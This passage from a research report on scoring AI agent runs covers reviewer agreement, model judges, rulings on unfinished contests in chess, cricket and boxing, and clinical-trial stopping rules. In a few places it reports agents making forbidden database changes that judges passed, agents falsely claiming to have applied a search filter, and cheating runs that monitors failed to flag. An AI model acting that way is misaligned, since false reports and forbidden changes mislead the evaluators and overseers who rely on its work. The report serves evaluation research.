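| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Did it follow the policy? (first round) | 65.0% | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Did it follow the policy? (second round) | 74.2% | 0.306 | 0.595 |
| Was it right to change the database, or to leave it alone? | 75.0% | 0.477 | 0.526 |

Between the two policy rounds, the reviewers met and decided to judge only whether the final state complied, so that an agent could correct an earlier mistake without penalty. They then independently judged all 120 runs again. Agreement rose by 9 points, but kappa fell slightly because both reviewers answered "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement from about 49% to 63%. The meeting may have made the rule clearer, but some of the extra agreement probably arose because the more lenient rule made "compliant" the usual answer.

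The reviewers disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 runs and settled these cases at a second meeting. Im compared the four methods with the final verdicts, weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 runs. For the question of whether the agent had handled the request correctly, the results were:

| Method | Agreement with the reviewers | Wrongly passed (share of all runs) | Wrongly failed (share of all runs) |
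|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Rule-based check | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Model judge with the policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Model judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |

Native scoring did best, but the reviewers rejected its verdict on nearly a fifth of runs. None of the four methods predicted the reviewers' policy verdicts better than labeling every run "compliant" would. That comparison is less reliable than the one in the table because the reviewers disagreed with each other about policy.

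In 11 of the sampled runs, the agent made a forbidden database change. The model judge passed all 11, with or without the policy, while native scoring and the rule-based check caught them all. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the reviewers considered correct on every question, compared with 11 of those 55 without the policy. Eleven cases is a small number, and all the judges came from one company, but these results are a good reason to test a judge on known failures before relying on it.

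Verdicts also depend on how much of the run a judge can see. In some setups, a model checked each database change before the agent could make it, but the software showed the model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, an order's status appeared at character 950, so the model kept rejecting a valid change. Im found a similar fault in the files prepared for the human reviewers and fixed it before they began. Otherwise, both reviewers could have missed the same evidence and agreed on the wrong verdict.

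### Human agreement in other evaluations

Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 measured how often people agree when they judge agent runs. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains expert verdicts on 1,302 web-browsing runs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers 931 runs by agents that operate phones, and *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) covers agents that work across several computer applications.

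Other studies had people judge the finished work instead of the run. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video production. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals to compare AI models' work with a human expert's.

| Study | What people judged | Who judged | What they saw | Agreement |
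|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Whether a web run succeeded | Six researchers who study web agents | Screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning | 89.3% |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Whether a phone run succeeded | Nine graduate students, two to four per run | Video, screenshots, actions and reasoning | 88.4% |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether a run completed the whole task | AI graduate students, two per run on a 30% sample | Instructions, scoring rules, actions and screenshots | 89.2% to 98.6%, depending on the agent |
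| Mazeika and colleagues | Whether a reasonable client would accept the work | Trained evaluators, three per project | The brief, input files, a professional's version and the agent's version | 94.4% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work was better | Professionals in the relevant occupation | The request, reference files and unlabelled work | 70.8% |

The web and phone figures are fairly reliable because successes and failures were nearly balanced. If both judges passed runs at the overall success rate, kappa would be a little under 0.8 for both. But Lù and colleagues used a second judge only for one agent's runs on WebArena, so the 89.3% may not apply to their other benchmarks. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.88, though the agent whose runs had the highest agreement (98.6%) did not have the highest kappa.

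The 94.4% agreement on freelance projects is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of them. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how often individual evaluators accepted a project, so we can't calculate kappa. It would be about 0.4 if they accepted 5% of projects and close to zero if they accepted 3%.

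Mazeika and colleagues also checked the verdicts by auditing every success, and two of them re-examined a rejected piece of work from each of 50 random projects without finding a mistake. The error rate among rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, and correcting that many errors could more than triple a score of 2.5%.

Agreement also depends on how good the agents are. Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable. This is easy when flaws are obvious, and the researchers expected agreement to fall as agents improved. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models. The best score on the freelance projects has since risen to 15.8%, but Scale AI still quotes the 94.4% figure on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard.

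Patwardhan and colleagues calculated their 70.8% agreement with a different formula. Each grader gives 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, where H₁ and H₂ are two graders' scores. A grader who calls a tie therefore half agrees with one who picks a winner. Mazeika and colleagues, whose evaluators compared two agents' work, gave no partial credit and reported 56.9% agreement. Only 5.9% of pairs preferred opposite agents, so Patwardhan and colleagues' formula would put their agreement at about 75%.

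### How well model judges match people

Some model judges match people about as often as people match one another. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), which tests agents in 16 computer applications, a model judge agreed on 97.0% of runs with people who had not seen its scores, with a kappa of 0.94. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, the figures were 89% and 0.77. But kappa there ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 depending on which person's verdicts the judge was compared with, so a judge tested against only one person could look much better or worse than it is.

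Lù and colleagues found worse results when they tested 12 model judges. At least 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures according to the experts. The benchmarks' own rules made fewer such mistakes but passed only 56% of the successful runs.

Both kinds of automatic scoring could also rank agents differently than experts did. On WebArena, experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%, and the benchmark's rules gave them 25.6% and 29.5%, so both methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL first. Lù and colleagues found that judges sometimes accepted an agent's false claims about its work, such as having applied a search filter when it had not.

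A judge that works on older agents may fail on newer ones. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a model judge for the freelance projects. The researchers set its threshold so that the average success rate it gave four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. When they applied it to two newer models, it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%.

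It still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Similarly, Brueckner and colleagues' three model judges largely agreed on the order of the nine models but not on how good they were. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two models reached the score for acceptable work. Model judges are therefore more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often an agent succeeds, although the WebArena results show that they can get the order wrong too.

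### Are partial runs harder to judge?

No study seems to have measured whether judges agree less about partial runs than about finished ones. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It re-examined Lù and colleagues' data, in which experts had labelled 94% of the 707 runs that exceeded their step limit as failures. With so few successes, two judges would agree on about 89% of those runs by chance, as in the worked example. Percentage agreement could therefore be higher for partial runs than for finished ones, even if judges found the rare successes harder to recognise.

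Verdicts on finished runs are not always reliable either. Another expert checked 30 finished runs that had a success label and looked good, and called 8 of them failures.

Agreement probably also depends on what judges have to decide. Deciding whether unfinished work already meets the goal is much like judging a finished run, but deciding whether the agent would have succeeded with more time requires a forecast based on how the agent was working. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* found that its automatic judge agreed with people less about an agent's process than about its outcome. Human judges may well agree less about forecasts too, but that is a guess.

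A direct test could start with 300 finished runs, half of them successes. Researchers would copy each record, cut the copy off at the halfway point, and continue the run from there several times to learn how often it succeeds. Two people would independently judge each full record, and two others would judge the shortened copy. The second pair would say whether the task was already complete and, as a separate question, whether the agent would complete it if it continued.

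Using the same runs in both groups would keep differences in task difficulty from affecting the comparison. The continuations would also show whether judges who agreed were right. With 300 runs, a 10-point difference in agreement would be distinguishable from chance, but a 5-point difference might not be.

### Settling disagreements

A majority vote is the simplest way to settle a disagreement. If three judges each make independent mistakes on 10% of runs, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. The benefit disappears if the judges all make the same mistakes. Asking Im's model judge a third time would hardly have helped, because it kept passing the same forbidden changes.

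A third reviewer who judges only the runs on which the first two disagree can produce the same verdicts as a three-person vote with less work. In the example with 100 runs, the first two disagree on 8, so the total is 208 reviews instead of 300. The verdicts are equivalent only if the third reviewer judges without seeing the earlier ones. A senior reviewer who reads both sides' reasons may decide better, but the result then depends heavily on one person.

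*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* used a third annotator for disputed runs. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use agents, used three independent annotators and sent their disagreements to further review. It dropped runs that still had quality problems instead of forcing a verdict.

Discussion works best when one reviewer has missed something or the rules are unclear. Im and the second reviewer found that their rules did not cover customers who confirm a request and then end the conversation before the agent acts. They wrote a rule and applied it to all seven such runs. Lù and colleagues also settled disputes by discussion. The more confident or senior person may win a discussion, so reviewers should record their own verdicts first. Clinical trials often give similar decisions to committees that are not told which treatment each patient received.

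Leaving out disputed runs is a poor way to test a judge, because those runs are often the hardest. In *Hippo* (2026), two people checked 200 web runs that had passed automatic evaluation, looking for successes that came from luck. They agreed on 195. The researchers left out the five disagreements and one inconclusive case. A model judge matched the people on 183 of the remaining 194 runs, or 94.3%. If all six omitted runs had counted against the judge, its agreement would have been 91.5%.

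Reporting the split shows how much the score depends on how disputes are settled. In the worked example, both reviewers passed 90 runs and at least one passed 98, so the score could be anywhere from 90% to 98%. An evaluator can publish a single score from a vote and give this range beside it. It also helps to check whether the main findings hold without the disputed verdicts. Im did this and found that the rule-based check still beat the model judge by about the same margin, but the ranking of methods on policy changed.

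Evaluators should also keep each judge's original verdicts. *VABench* collected 87,696 individual judgments but kept only the vote totals for each run, so nobody can tell whether one judge was consistently stricter than the others.

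## How do competitions decide unfinished contests?

Sports and games have written rules for contests that end early. Most of these rules let the contest finish under tighter limits or apply a formula that both sides knew beforehand, so no official has to guess who would have won. Computer chess tournaments do predict results, but chess has unusually good ways to check the predictions.

### Judging the final position

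Amateur chess leagues often play on weekday evenings, and for decades some games were unfinished when the hall closed. The teams sent the final position to a strong player, who analysed it and declared a result. This is called adjudication, and correspondence chess, in which a game can take months, also uses it. According to *Frequently Asked Questions About Adjudication* by CCLA, an American correspondence league, the adjudicator can sometimes prove the result, for instance by finding a forced checkmate. Otherwise, the adjudicator usually awards a win for extra pieces but not for better-placed ones.

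The player who claims to be winning must therefore prove it. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) takes the same approach. ICCF (2020) requires anyone who claims a win to submit supporting analysis, and ICCF (2018) treats a player who misses the 14-day deadline as having claimed a draw.

In 2022, the federation had so many games to settle that it used a chess engine to evaluate them all. People reviewed the games in which the engine's evaluation passed a threshold, and ICCF reported that slightly fewer than 60 ended as wins. The other games apparently were not reviewed, so any win the engine missed would have stayed a draw. METR's reviewers can likewise miss a cheating run when a monitor fails to flag it.

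A chess adjudicator decides an unfinished game by working out what would happen if both sides played perfectly. That standard doesn't work for agent runs, because a perfect agent could take over almost any failing run, undo the damage and write the correct fix, so nearly every unfinished run would count as a success. An evaluator instead has to judge what this particular agent would have done, which is harder.

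League chess largely gave up adjudication once quickplay finishes became common. In a quickplay finish, each player must make all remaining moves within a fixed time, so the game ends the same evening. Chess engines probably hastened the change by letting any player check an adjudicator's ruling at home. Online organisers also prefer a finished game. Internet Chess Club's *adjFAQ* says administrators will do all they can to make an absent opponent resume if there is any doubt about the result.

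An evaluator could copy the quickplay finish by giving a run that reaches its limit a small final budget and telling the agent to finish. This produces a real result instead of a predicted one, but the result reflects how the agent works under time pressure. METR's harness does something similar when it reminds models to submit their work.

### A draw claim with two minutes left

In a quickplay finish, a player with plenty of time can shuffle pieces in a level position until the opponent's clock runs out. FIDE's *Laws of Chess* (2026), the rules of the international chess federation, let a player with less than two minutes left claim a draw by arguing that the opponent cannot win "by normal means" or is not trying to. Players can make this claim only if the organisers announced the option beforehand and the clocks do not add time with each move.

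The arbiter can declare a draw, reject the claim or postpone the decision. If the arbiter postpones it, the game continues, with the arbiter watching if possible, and the claimant's opponent may get two extra minutes. The arbiter can then rule later in the game or just after a player's time runs out, so that player can still get a draw.

Postponing the decision helps most when the dispute is about whether the opponent is trying, because the next few moves provide evidence. FIDE's rule for games without an arbiter present also uses moves as evidence of effort. A draw claim ends the game, and the player sends the final position to an arbiter elsewhere. If the claim is that the opponent was making no effort, the player must also send the record of moves. Judging the final position is like scoring an agent run's end state, and judging the record of moves is like reading its trajectory.

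An operator who suspects that an agent is stuck could similarly postpone the verdict by noting the time, letting the run continue for a set period and judging what the agent does in that period. SiMDex's two-minute allowance for stalled robots is much the same. But a chess arbiter who remains unsure can declare a draw, which a pass-or-fail task doesn't allow. The arbiter can also apply a definition of "normal means" that includes having a realistic chance of winning other than on time. Evaluators have no agreed definition of a realistic chance of recovery for an agent.

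### When the engines agree

Chess engines evaluate positions in pawns, so +2 means an advantage worth about two pawns. Many engine tournaments end a game once the evaluations stay beyond a threshold for long enough. This resembles the threshold classifiers for agent runs, except that the competing engines supply the predictions.

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) used a rule for deciding unfinished games for years. The testing tools described in Debian's *cutechess-cli* and GNU's XBoard manual also use one. Next Chess Move, which tests new versions of the engine Stockfish, publishes its settings. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a similar rule for Go.

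| Where | Whose evaluation counts | When the game ends as a win |
|---|---|---|
| TCEC season 13 | Both engines | Beyond 6.5 pawns for 8 turns in a row |
| TCEC season 14 | Both engines | Beyond 10 pawns for 10 turns in a row |
| XBoard | Both engines | Beyond a threshold the user sets, for 6 turns in a row |
| Next Chess Move, 2025 | The losing engine | At least 6 pawns behind for 3 of its own moves |
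| *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* | Both sides | Loser's estimated chance below 5% for 5 turns |

A rule that relies only on the losing engine's score in effect lets that engine resign. In the forum thread *The problem with adjudication based on score* (2019), one poster argued that such a loss is correct even if the position was actually a draw, because misjudging the position is part of the engine's play. The same reasoning applies to agents that give up, but not to wrong predictions by a separate classifier, because the agent had no part in them.

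TCEC's threshold mattered in the season 14 final, a 100-game match in 2019 between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. In game 65, Leela reached a winning endgame, and Stockfish's evaluation showed that Stockfish was clearly lost. But Leela did not find the winning plan, and the game ended as a draw under the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Haworth and Hernandez (2019) report in *TCEC14* that the season 13 threshold would have given Leela the win. Stockfish won the match by 50.5 points to 49.5, so a Leela win in game 65 would have made it a 50–50 tie if every other game had gone the same way.

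A poster in another forum thread, *Cutechess-cli questions*, suggested that awarding such wins may measure strength better, because the engine that was far ahead probably played the better game. But finishing a won game is part of playing chess well, so awarding the win early is like crediting a coding agent with a fix that it would later have broken.

By season 20, which began in November 2020, TCEC had dropped its rule for stopping games early and scoring them as wins. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* says that decisive games then continued to checkmate or to an endgame with six pieces. The organisers kept a rule for stopping games early as draws. That rule ended 45% of the games in the season 25 final, according to *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023).

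An earlier version of TCEC's draw rule applied from move 35 if both evaluations stayed within 0.08 pawns of zero for five moves. As a safeguard, TCEC restarted the count after any capture or pawn move. A loop detector for agents could similarly restart its count whenever the agent changes a file.

Voided games also helped decide who played in the 2019 final. In the qualifying division, an engine called Komodo MCTS disconnected for a third time, so the organisers disqualified it and discounted all its games. Another engine, Komodo, had beaten it twice only because Komodo MCTS disconnected in drawn positions. Although the rule applied to every engine, removing the games took 4.5 points from Komodo and only 3.5 from Leela. Komodo's half-point lead over Leela became a half-point deficit, and Leela went to the final.

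### Checking the rulings

Chess endgame tablebases now list the result of every position with up to seven pieces, assuming perfect play. They let anyone check rulings on those positions exactly, which is impossible for most agent runs.

Even an exact table can give the wrong verdict if its rules differ slightly from the game's. *Cursed win at TCEC* discusses a game that the organisers' table scored as a win because it ignored the fifty-move rule, under which the position was a draw. H. G. Muller, one of the posters, preferred to make the engines play the remaining moves almost instantly from their own tables, which would end the game nearly as quickly without anyone assigning a result.

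Measured error rates for threshold rules are rare. In *Super Tournament XXXVII* (2023), a tournament organiser estimated that one program's default settings were right 98% of the time, but gave no measurements. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) provides better evidence. Braun trained a chess program on games against itself and let it resign positions it judged lost, to save computing time. In 20% of games, chosen before they started, the program was not allowed to resign. Those games showed how often resigning would have given up a draw or a win.

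The program could use a resignation threshold only after at least 100 such observations, and only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the error rate was at or below 2.5%. With the standard exact formula, meeting that limit takes at least 119 observations, even with no errors. The threshold could become stricter immediately but could relax only in small steps, and the measured error rate still rose above the target at times. EarlyEval's 3.3% error rate for runs stopped as failures on SWE-bench Verified is not far above that target.

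Braun also had to assign results to games that reached a maximum length. He tested several methods by letting games continue past the limit. A fresh search of the position at the limit identified the right winner in more than 98% of the games that someone went on to win. That figure leaves out draws, so Braun also compared the full predictions using the Brier score, which measures squared error, so lower is better. Early in training, the search scored 0.444, against 0.491 for counting the pieces. At a later stage, the scores were 0.193 and 0.388.

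The program stores the search's estimate as probabilities of a win, draw and loss instead of rounding it to one result. Evaluators could do the same with stopped runs. If ten runs each have a 70% chance of success, adding 0.7 for each gives the expected total of seven, whereas recording each as a success gives ten. The method works only if the probabilities are accurate for the agent under test, and it doesn't show which runs would have succeeded.

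A chess program can play out thousands of disputed positions with little compute, and each position contains nearly everything that matters for the rest of the game. But an agent's chance of recovery depends on its model, conversation history and harness, as well as the current state of its task.

### A par score for a shortened match

In one-day cricket, each side bats once and tries to score as many runs as it can. Its turn ends when it has used up its overs (sets of six balls) or ten of its batters are out. Rain can leave the second side with fewer overs than the first. An earlier rule for this situation worked badly in the 1992 World Cup semi-final, when South Africa needed 22 runs from 13 balls before a rain break and 21 from one ball after it.

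In cricket, the Duckworth–Lewis–Stern method estimates a fair target from the resources each side has. It combines overs and wickets into one percentage, because an over is worth less to a side that has few wickets left. In the published table for the method's simpler version, a side with 20 overs left has 56.6% of its resources if it has lost no wickets, but 11.9% if it has lost eight.

If the first side scores S runs with resources R₁, and the second has smaller resources R₂, the second side's par score is

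par = S × R₂/R₁.

Suppose the first side scores 250 with 100% of its resources and the second side has 80%. The par score is 250 × 0.8 = 200, so the second side needs 201 to win and 200 to tie. If rain ends the match during the second side's turn, officials compare its score with par for the resources it has used. A side chasing 250 that had used 70% of its resources would have a par of 175, so it would win with a score of 180.

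A one-day international cricket match usually has no result unless the second side has had the chance to face at least 20 overs. Evaluators could set a similar minimum for runs cut short by an outage and void any shorter runs. Cricket's method for revising targets in interrupted matches ignores how good the two sides are, so a champion gets the same target as a weak side in the same situation. A classifier that used an agent's identity to predict its result would let the agent's reputation affect its score.

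Par scores suit cricket because runs already scored count toward the result. Some agent benchmarks have a comparable measure, such as the number of required outcomes reached. But when an agent is fixing a software bug, its score may stay at zero until a single edit at step 23 fixes it. The cricket formula also draws on data from many past matches, whereas data from earlier agents may not apply to a new one, which may use its budget quite differently.

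### The same injury, four results

In boxing, the result of a stopped fight depends heavily on what caused the stoppage. Under the unified rules of the Association of Boxing Commissions, a cut severe enough to stop a fight can lead to four different results.

| Cause of the cut | Result |
|---|---|
| A legal punch | The injured boxer loses by technical knockout |
| An accidental foul, before four full rounds | No decision |
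| An accidental foul, after four full rounds | Technical decision: the boxer ahead on the judges' scorecards wins |
| An intentional foul that stops the fight at once | The boxer who committed the foul is disqualified |

In a technical decision, the judges add up their scores for the rounds fought so far, including the unfinished one, and do not predict the rest. Under UK AISI's rule for failed output, whether a run counts likewise depends on what caused the failure.

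A referee can also stop a fight because a boxer can no longer defend themselves. This is mainly to prevent serious injury, so stopping a fight too soon is a smaller mistake than stopping it too late. Most agent runs involve no such danger, and the evaluator can sometimes save the run's state and resume it. Stopping too soon is therefore harder to justify for an agent than for a boxer, unless the agent is about to do real damage.

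Boxers can also appeal to the commission that oversaw the fight, and the commission can change the result. An agent cannot appeal, and its developer may never learn that someone stopped a run early. Some other check, such as a second reviewer who looks at stopped runs, has to replace the appeal.

### Charging for help

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, had robots perform disaster-response tasks such as opening a door and turning a valve. The agency let people physically intervene to help a robot, but penalized the team for it. At the 2013 trials, a robot could earn up to three points for progress on each of eight tasks, plus a bonus point for finishing the task without an intervention. At the 2015 finals, each team had an hour to attempt eight tasks and lost ten minutes for each intervention.

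Three teams completed all eight tasks in the finals, so time decided their order. KAIST, from South Korea, won in 44 minutes 28 seconds, and IHMC, from Florida, came second in 50 minutes 26 seconds. A ten-minute penalty would have put KAIST behind IHMC, but it might not have affected the result of a team whose robot could not manage the next task anyway.

The ten-minute penalty kept a fallen robot in the contest, which suits an event meant to encourage progress. It is less suitable for measuring what an agent can do alone, because nobody knows whether ten minutes is the right penalty for being lifted off the ground.

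Evaluators who allow help also need to define what counts as help. Operators controlled the DARPA robots remotely throughout, often over a deliberately poor connection, and those commands did not count as interventions, although a person's command during a coding agent's run usually would. The distinction affected the third-placed team, Tartan Rescue. Its robot fell over at the door, but its operators got it back up by remote control and it completed all eight tasks. Ending the run at the first fall would have produced a false failure.

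## What have clinical trials learned about stopping early and judging outcomes?

In a clinical trial, researchers assign patients to treatments at random and compare the groups' outcomes. Enrolling enough patients can take years, so researchers usually check the results along the way and may stop the trial if one treatment is clearly better. An agent run is like one patient, and a series of runs is like the trial. The rules that medical statisticians developed for ending trials can therefore help an evaluator decide when to stop adding runs. They don't apply to cutting off a run in progress, which is more like ending one patient's treatment early.

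### How repeated looks produce false positives

A statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two treatments that are equally good. That holds only if researchers test once, after a fixed number of patients. If they test repeatedly and stop at the first significant result, a temporary lead has more chances to mislead them. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the overall chance of a false positive for evenly spaced tests at the 5% level:

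| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Testing a trial's data five times as it accumulates almost triples the chance of a false positive. That chance is still below the 23% for five separate experiments, because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones. With no limit on the number of tests, a false positive is certain.

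*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main guideline for reporting trials, misquotes one of these figures. It gives 19% for five looks, but that is Pocock's figure for ten. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes an earlier calculation that also gave nearly 20% for ten looks.

Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials from the 1970s. The researchers in 33 of them had analysed results while the trial was under way. Researchers from 38 of the trials answered a question about stopping rules, and 22 of those trials had none.

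### Stricter tests at each look

The simplest correction is to require the same stronger evidence at every look. Pocock calculated the p-value thresholds that keep the overall error rate at 5%. The p-value has to fall below 0.0158 for five looks and 0.0106 for ten, instead of 0.05.

Pocock applied this rule to a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, as if the researchers had planned five looks at the data. By the last look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which would be significant if nobody had looked earlier. Pocock called the second combination's advantage interesting but inconclusive.

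O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. It uses z, the observed difference divided by its standard error, which measures how large a difference chance typically produces. With five looks, the threshold at look k is

z = 2.04 × √(5/k).

Lan and DeMets (1983) compare the two boundaries in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*. The p-values in the table are two-sided equivalents of their z thresholds.

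| Look | Pocock: z (p-value) | O'Brien–Fleming: z (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) |
| 2 | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0012) |
| 3 | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.0085) |
| 4 | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) |
| 5 | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end then needs much stronger evidence than an ordinary one. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary rarely stops a trial near the start and requires only slightly stronger evidence at the end. The lymphoma trial's final z of 2.06 would just have passed this boundary, so anyone who chooses the boundary after seeing the data can also choose whether the result counts as significant.

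Planned interim looks at the data add little to the maximum sample size under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, a 2023 simulation of website experiments, one look raised the maximum per group from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on the type of stopping rule.

A well-known use of this boundary was the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave 3,837 patients either the drug propranolol or a placebo after a heart attack. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe how the trial's monitoring board planned seven looks at the death rates. The evidence came close to the boundary at the fifth look and crossed it at the sixth, when z was 2.82 and the threshold was 2.23. The board stopped the trial almost a year early, but only after long discussion. The drug clearly helped for three years, but stopping meant the trial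 could not show whether it still helped after five.

### A budget for errors

The heart attack trial also showed a weakness in these boundaries. Researchers had to fix the number of looks at the data in advance and space them by equal numbers of deaths, but the board met on calendar dates. The method also didn't allow an extra look between the fifth and sixth if the board had wanted one.

Lan and DeMets solved this by treating the 5% error rate as a budget that researchers spend during the trial. Let t be the fraction of the planned data collected so far, such as the number of patients divided by the target. Before the trial, researchers choose a function α(t) for the total error they may have spent by then. It starts at 0 and reaches α, the full error rate, when t = 1. Lan and DeMets give three examples:

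- α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z₀/√t), which closely matches the O'Brien–Fleming boundary
- α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t), which roughly matches Pocock's
- α(t) = αt, which spends the budget evenly

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z₀ is 1.96 for a one-sided test with α = 5%. Halfway through such a trial, the O'Brien–Fleming type has spent about 0.6 of the 5 percentage points, the Pocock type 3.1 and the even type 2.5.

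At each look, researchers set the threshold so that the chance of crossing it for the first time equals the newly available part of the budget. Under the even function, 1 percentage point is available at a first look one fifth of the way through, which gives a threshold of z = 2.33. The calculation uses only the current and earlier looks, so researchers can leave the number and timing of later looks undecided.

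Researchers could abuse this flexibility by scheduling extra looks when a result gets close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that with O'Brien–Fleming-type and Pocock-type spending functions, more than doubling the number of looks after a strong trend has very little effect on the overall error rate. But someone who deliberately exploits a badly chosen function can double the error rate.

### Stopping because success is unlikely

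Researchers may also stop a trial for futility, when it has little chance of showing a benefit. The usual measure is conditional power, the chance of a positive final result given the data so far and an assumed treatment effect. Lan and DeMets describe a rule under which researchers consider stopping once conditional power falls below a threshold, and suggest that the threshold should change during the trial.

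Suppose an evaluator plans 200 runs of an agent and will approve it if at least 120 succeed. After 100 runs, the agent has 50 successes, so it needs 70 more in the remaining 100. If its true success rate is 60%, as its developers hope, the chance of that is about 2.5%. Most evaluators would stop and skip the other 100 runs. This differs from using a classifier to predict that one run will fail, because every run that started has finished and has its true score.

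Stopping for futility can hide a real improvement, though it cannot create a false positive. In the website simulations, experiments that stopped for futility without a properly designed boundary detected real differences much less often than the planned 80% of the time. EarlyEval's failure classifier could likewise lower scores but not raise them.

Trials also stop for safety, often on less evidence than they would need to show a benefit. DeMets and Lan mention a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat that stopped with less than 10% of the expected events recorded, because the drugs were unexpectedly harmful. Someone testing an agent for dangerous behaviour might likewise require less evidence to raise an alarm than to declare the agent safe.

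### Do trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit?

These boundaries control how often researchers falsely claim a difference, but they do not ensure that the measured size of the difference is right. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) measured how far off that size can be by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same 63 medical questions that had not. The reviewers who matched the trials could not see the results.

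For each question, Bassler and colleagues compared the relative risk in trials stopped early with the relative risk in the others. A relative risk is the rate of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the rate without it, so lower is better. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show a reduction of about 43%.

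The gap depended heavily on how many outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks, the stopped trials had recorded:

| Events in the stopped trial | Ratio of relative risks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 | 0.31 to 0.44 |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.77 |
| More than 500 | 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.96 |

About three quarters of the trials that stopped early had a formal stopping rule, but having one made no significant difference once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events. They recommend rules that require many events before a trial can stop.

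Several statisticians objected in letters under the heading *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor argued that the comparison was circular. A trial stops early because its results look unusually good, so sorting trials by whether they stopped early also sorts them by their results. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a whole procedure, including the trials that could have stopped early but didn't. They wrote that the bias is negligible when averaged over all these trials, and that leaving the stopped trials out of a combined analysis would itself create bias.

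An example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose many evaluators test an agent whose true success rate is 50%. Each runs the agent 10 times, stops if at least 8 runs succeed, and otherwise runs it 10 more times.

| Evaluations | Share of all evaluations | Average measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after 10 runs | 5.5% | 82.1% |
| Continued to 20 runs | 94.5% | 49.1% |
| All | 100% | 50.9% |

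The evaluations that stopped early overstate the agent's ability by 32 percentage points, but the average score across all evaluations is off by less than one point. Pooling all the runs instead of averaging the scores gives an expected share of successes of exactly 50%. Leaving out the evaluations that stopped early lowers the estimate to 49.1%.

Bassler and colleagues' matched comparison is like comparing 82.1% with 49.1%. They also compared the stopped trials with all trials combined, including the stopped ones, and got a ratio of 0.85. In their reply to the letters, they said the true exaggeration might lie anywhere between the two ratios and argued that it was substantial either way. The dependence on the number of events doesn't settle the dispute, because selection alone would produce it, since a small trial can cross a stopping boundary only if its observed effect is very large.

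Some of the comparisons may also have been poor matches. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney pointed out that one set of trials stopped early tested a drug in patients who had had breast cancer surgery, while two of the three comparison trials involved cancer that had spread. Bassler and colleagues replied that cancer trials as a whole showed about the same gap as the other trials.

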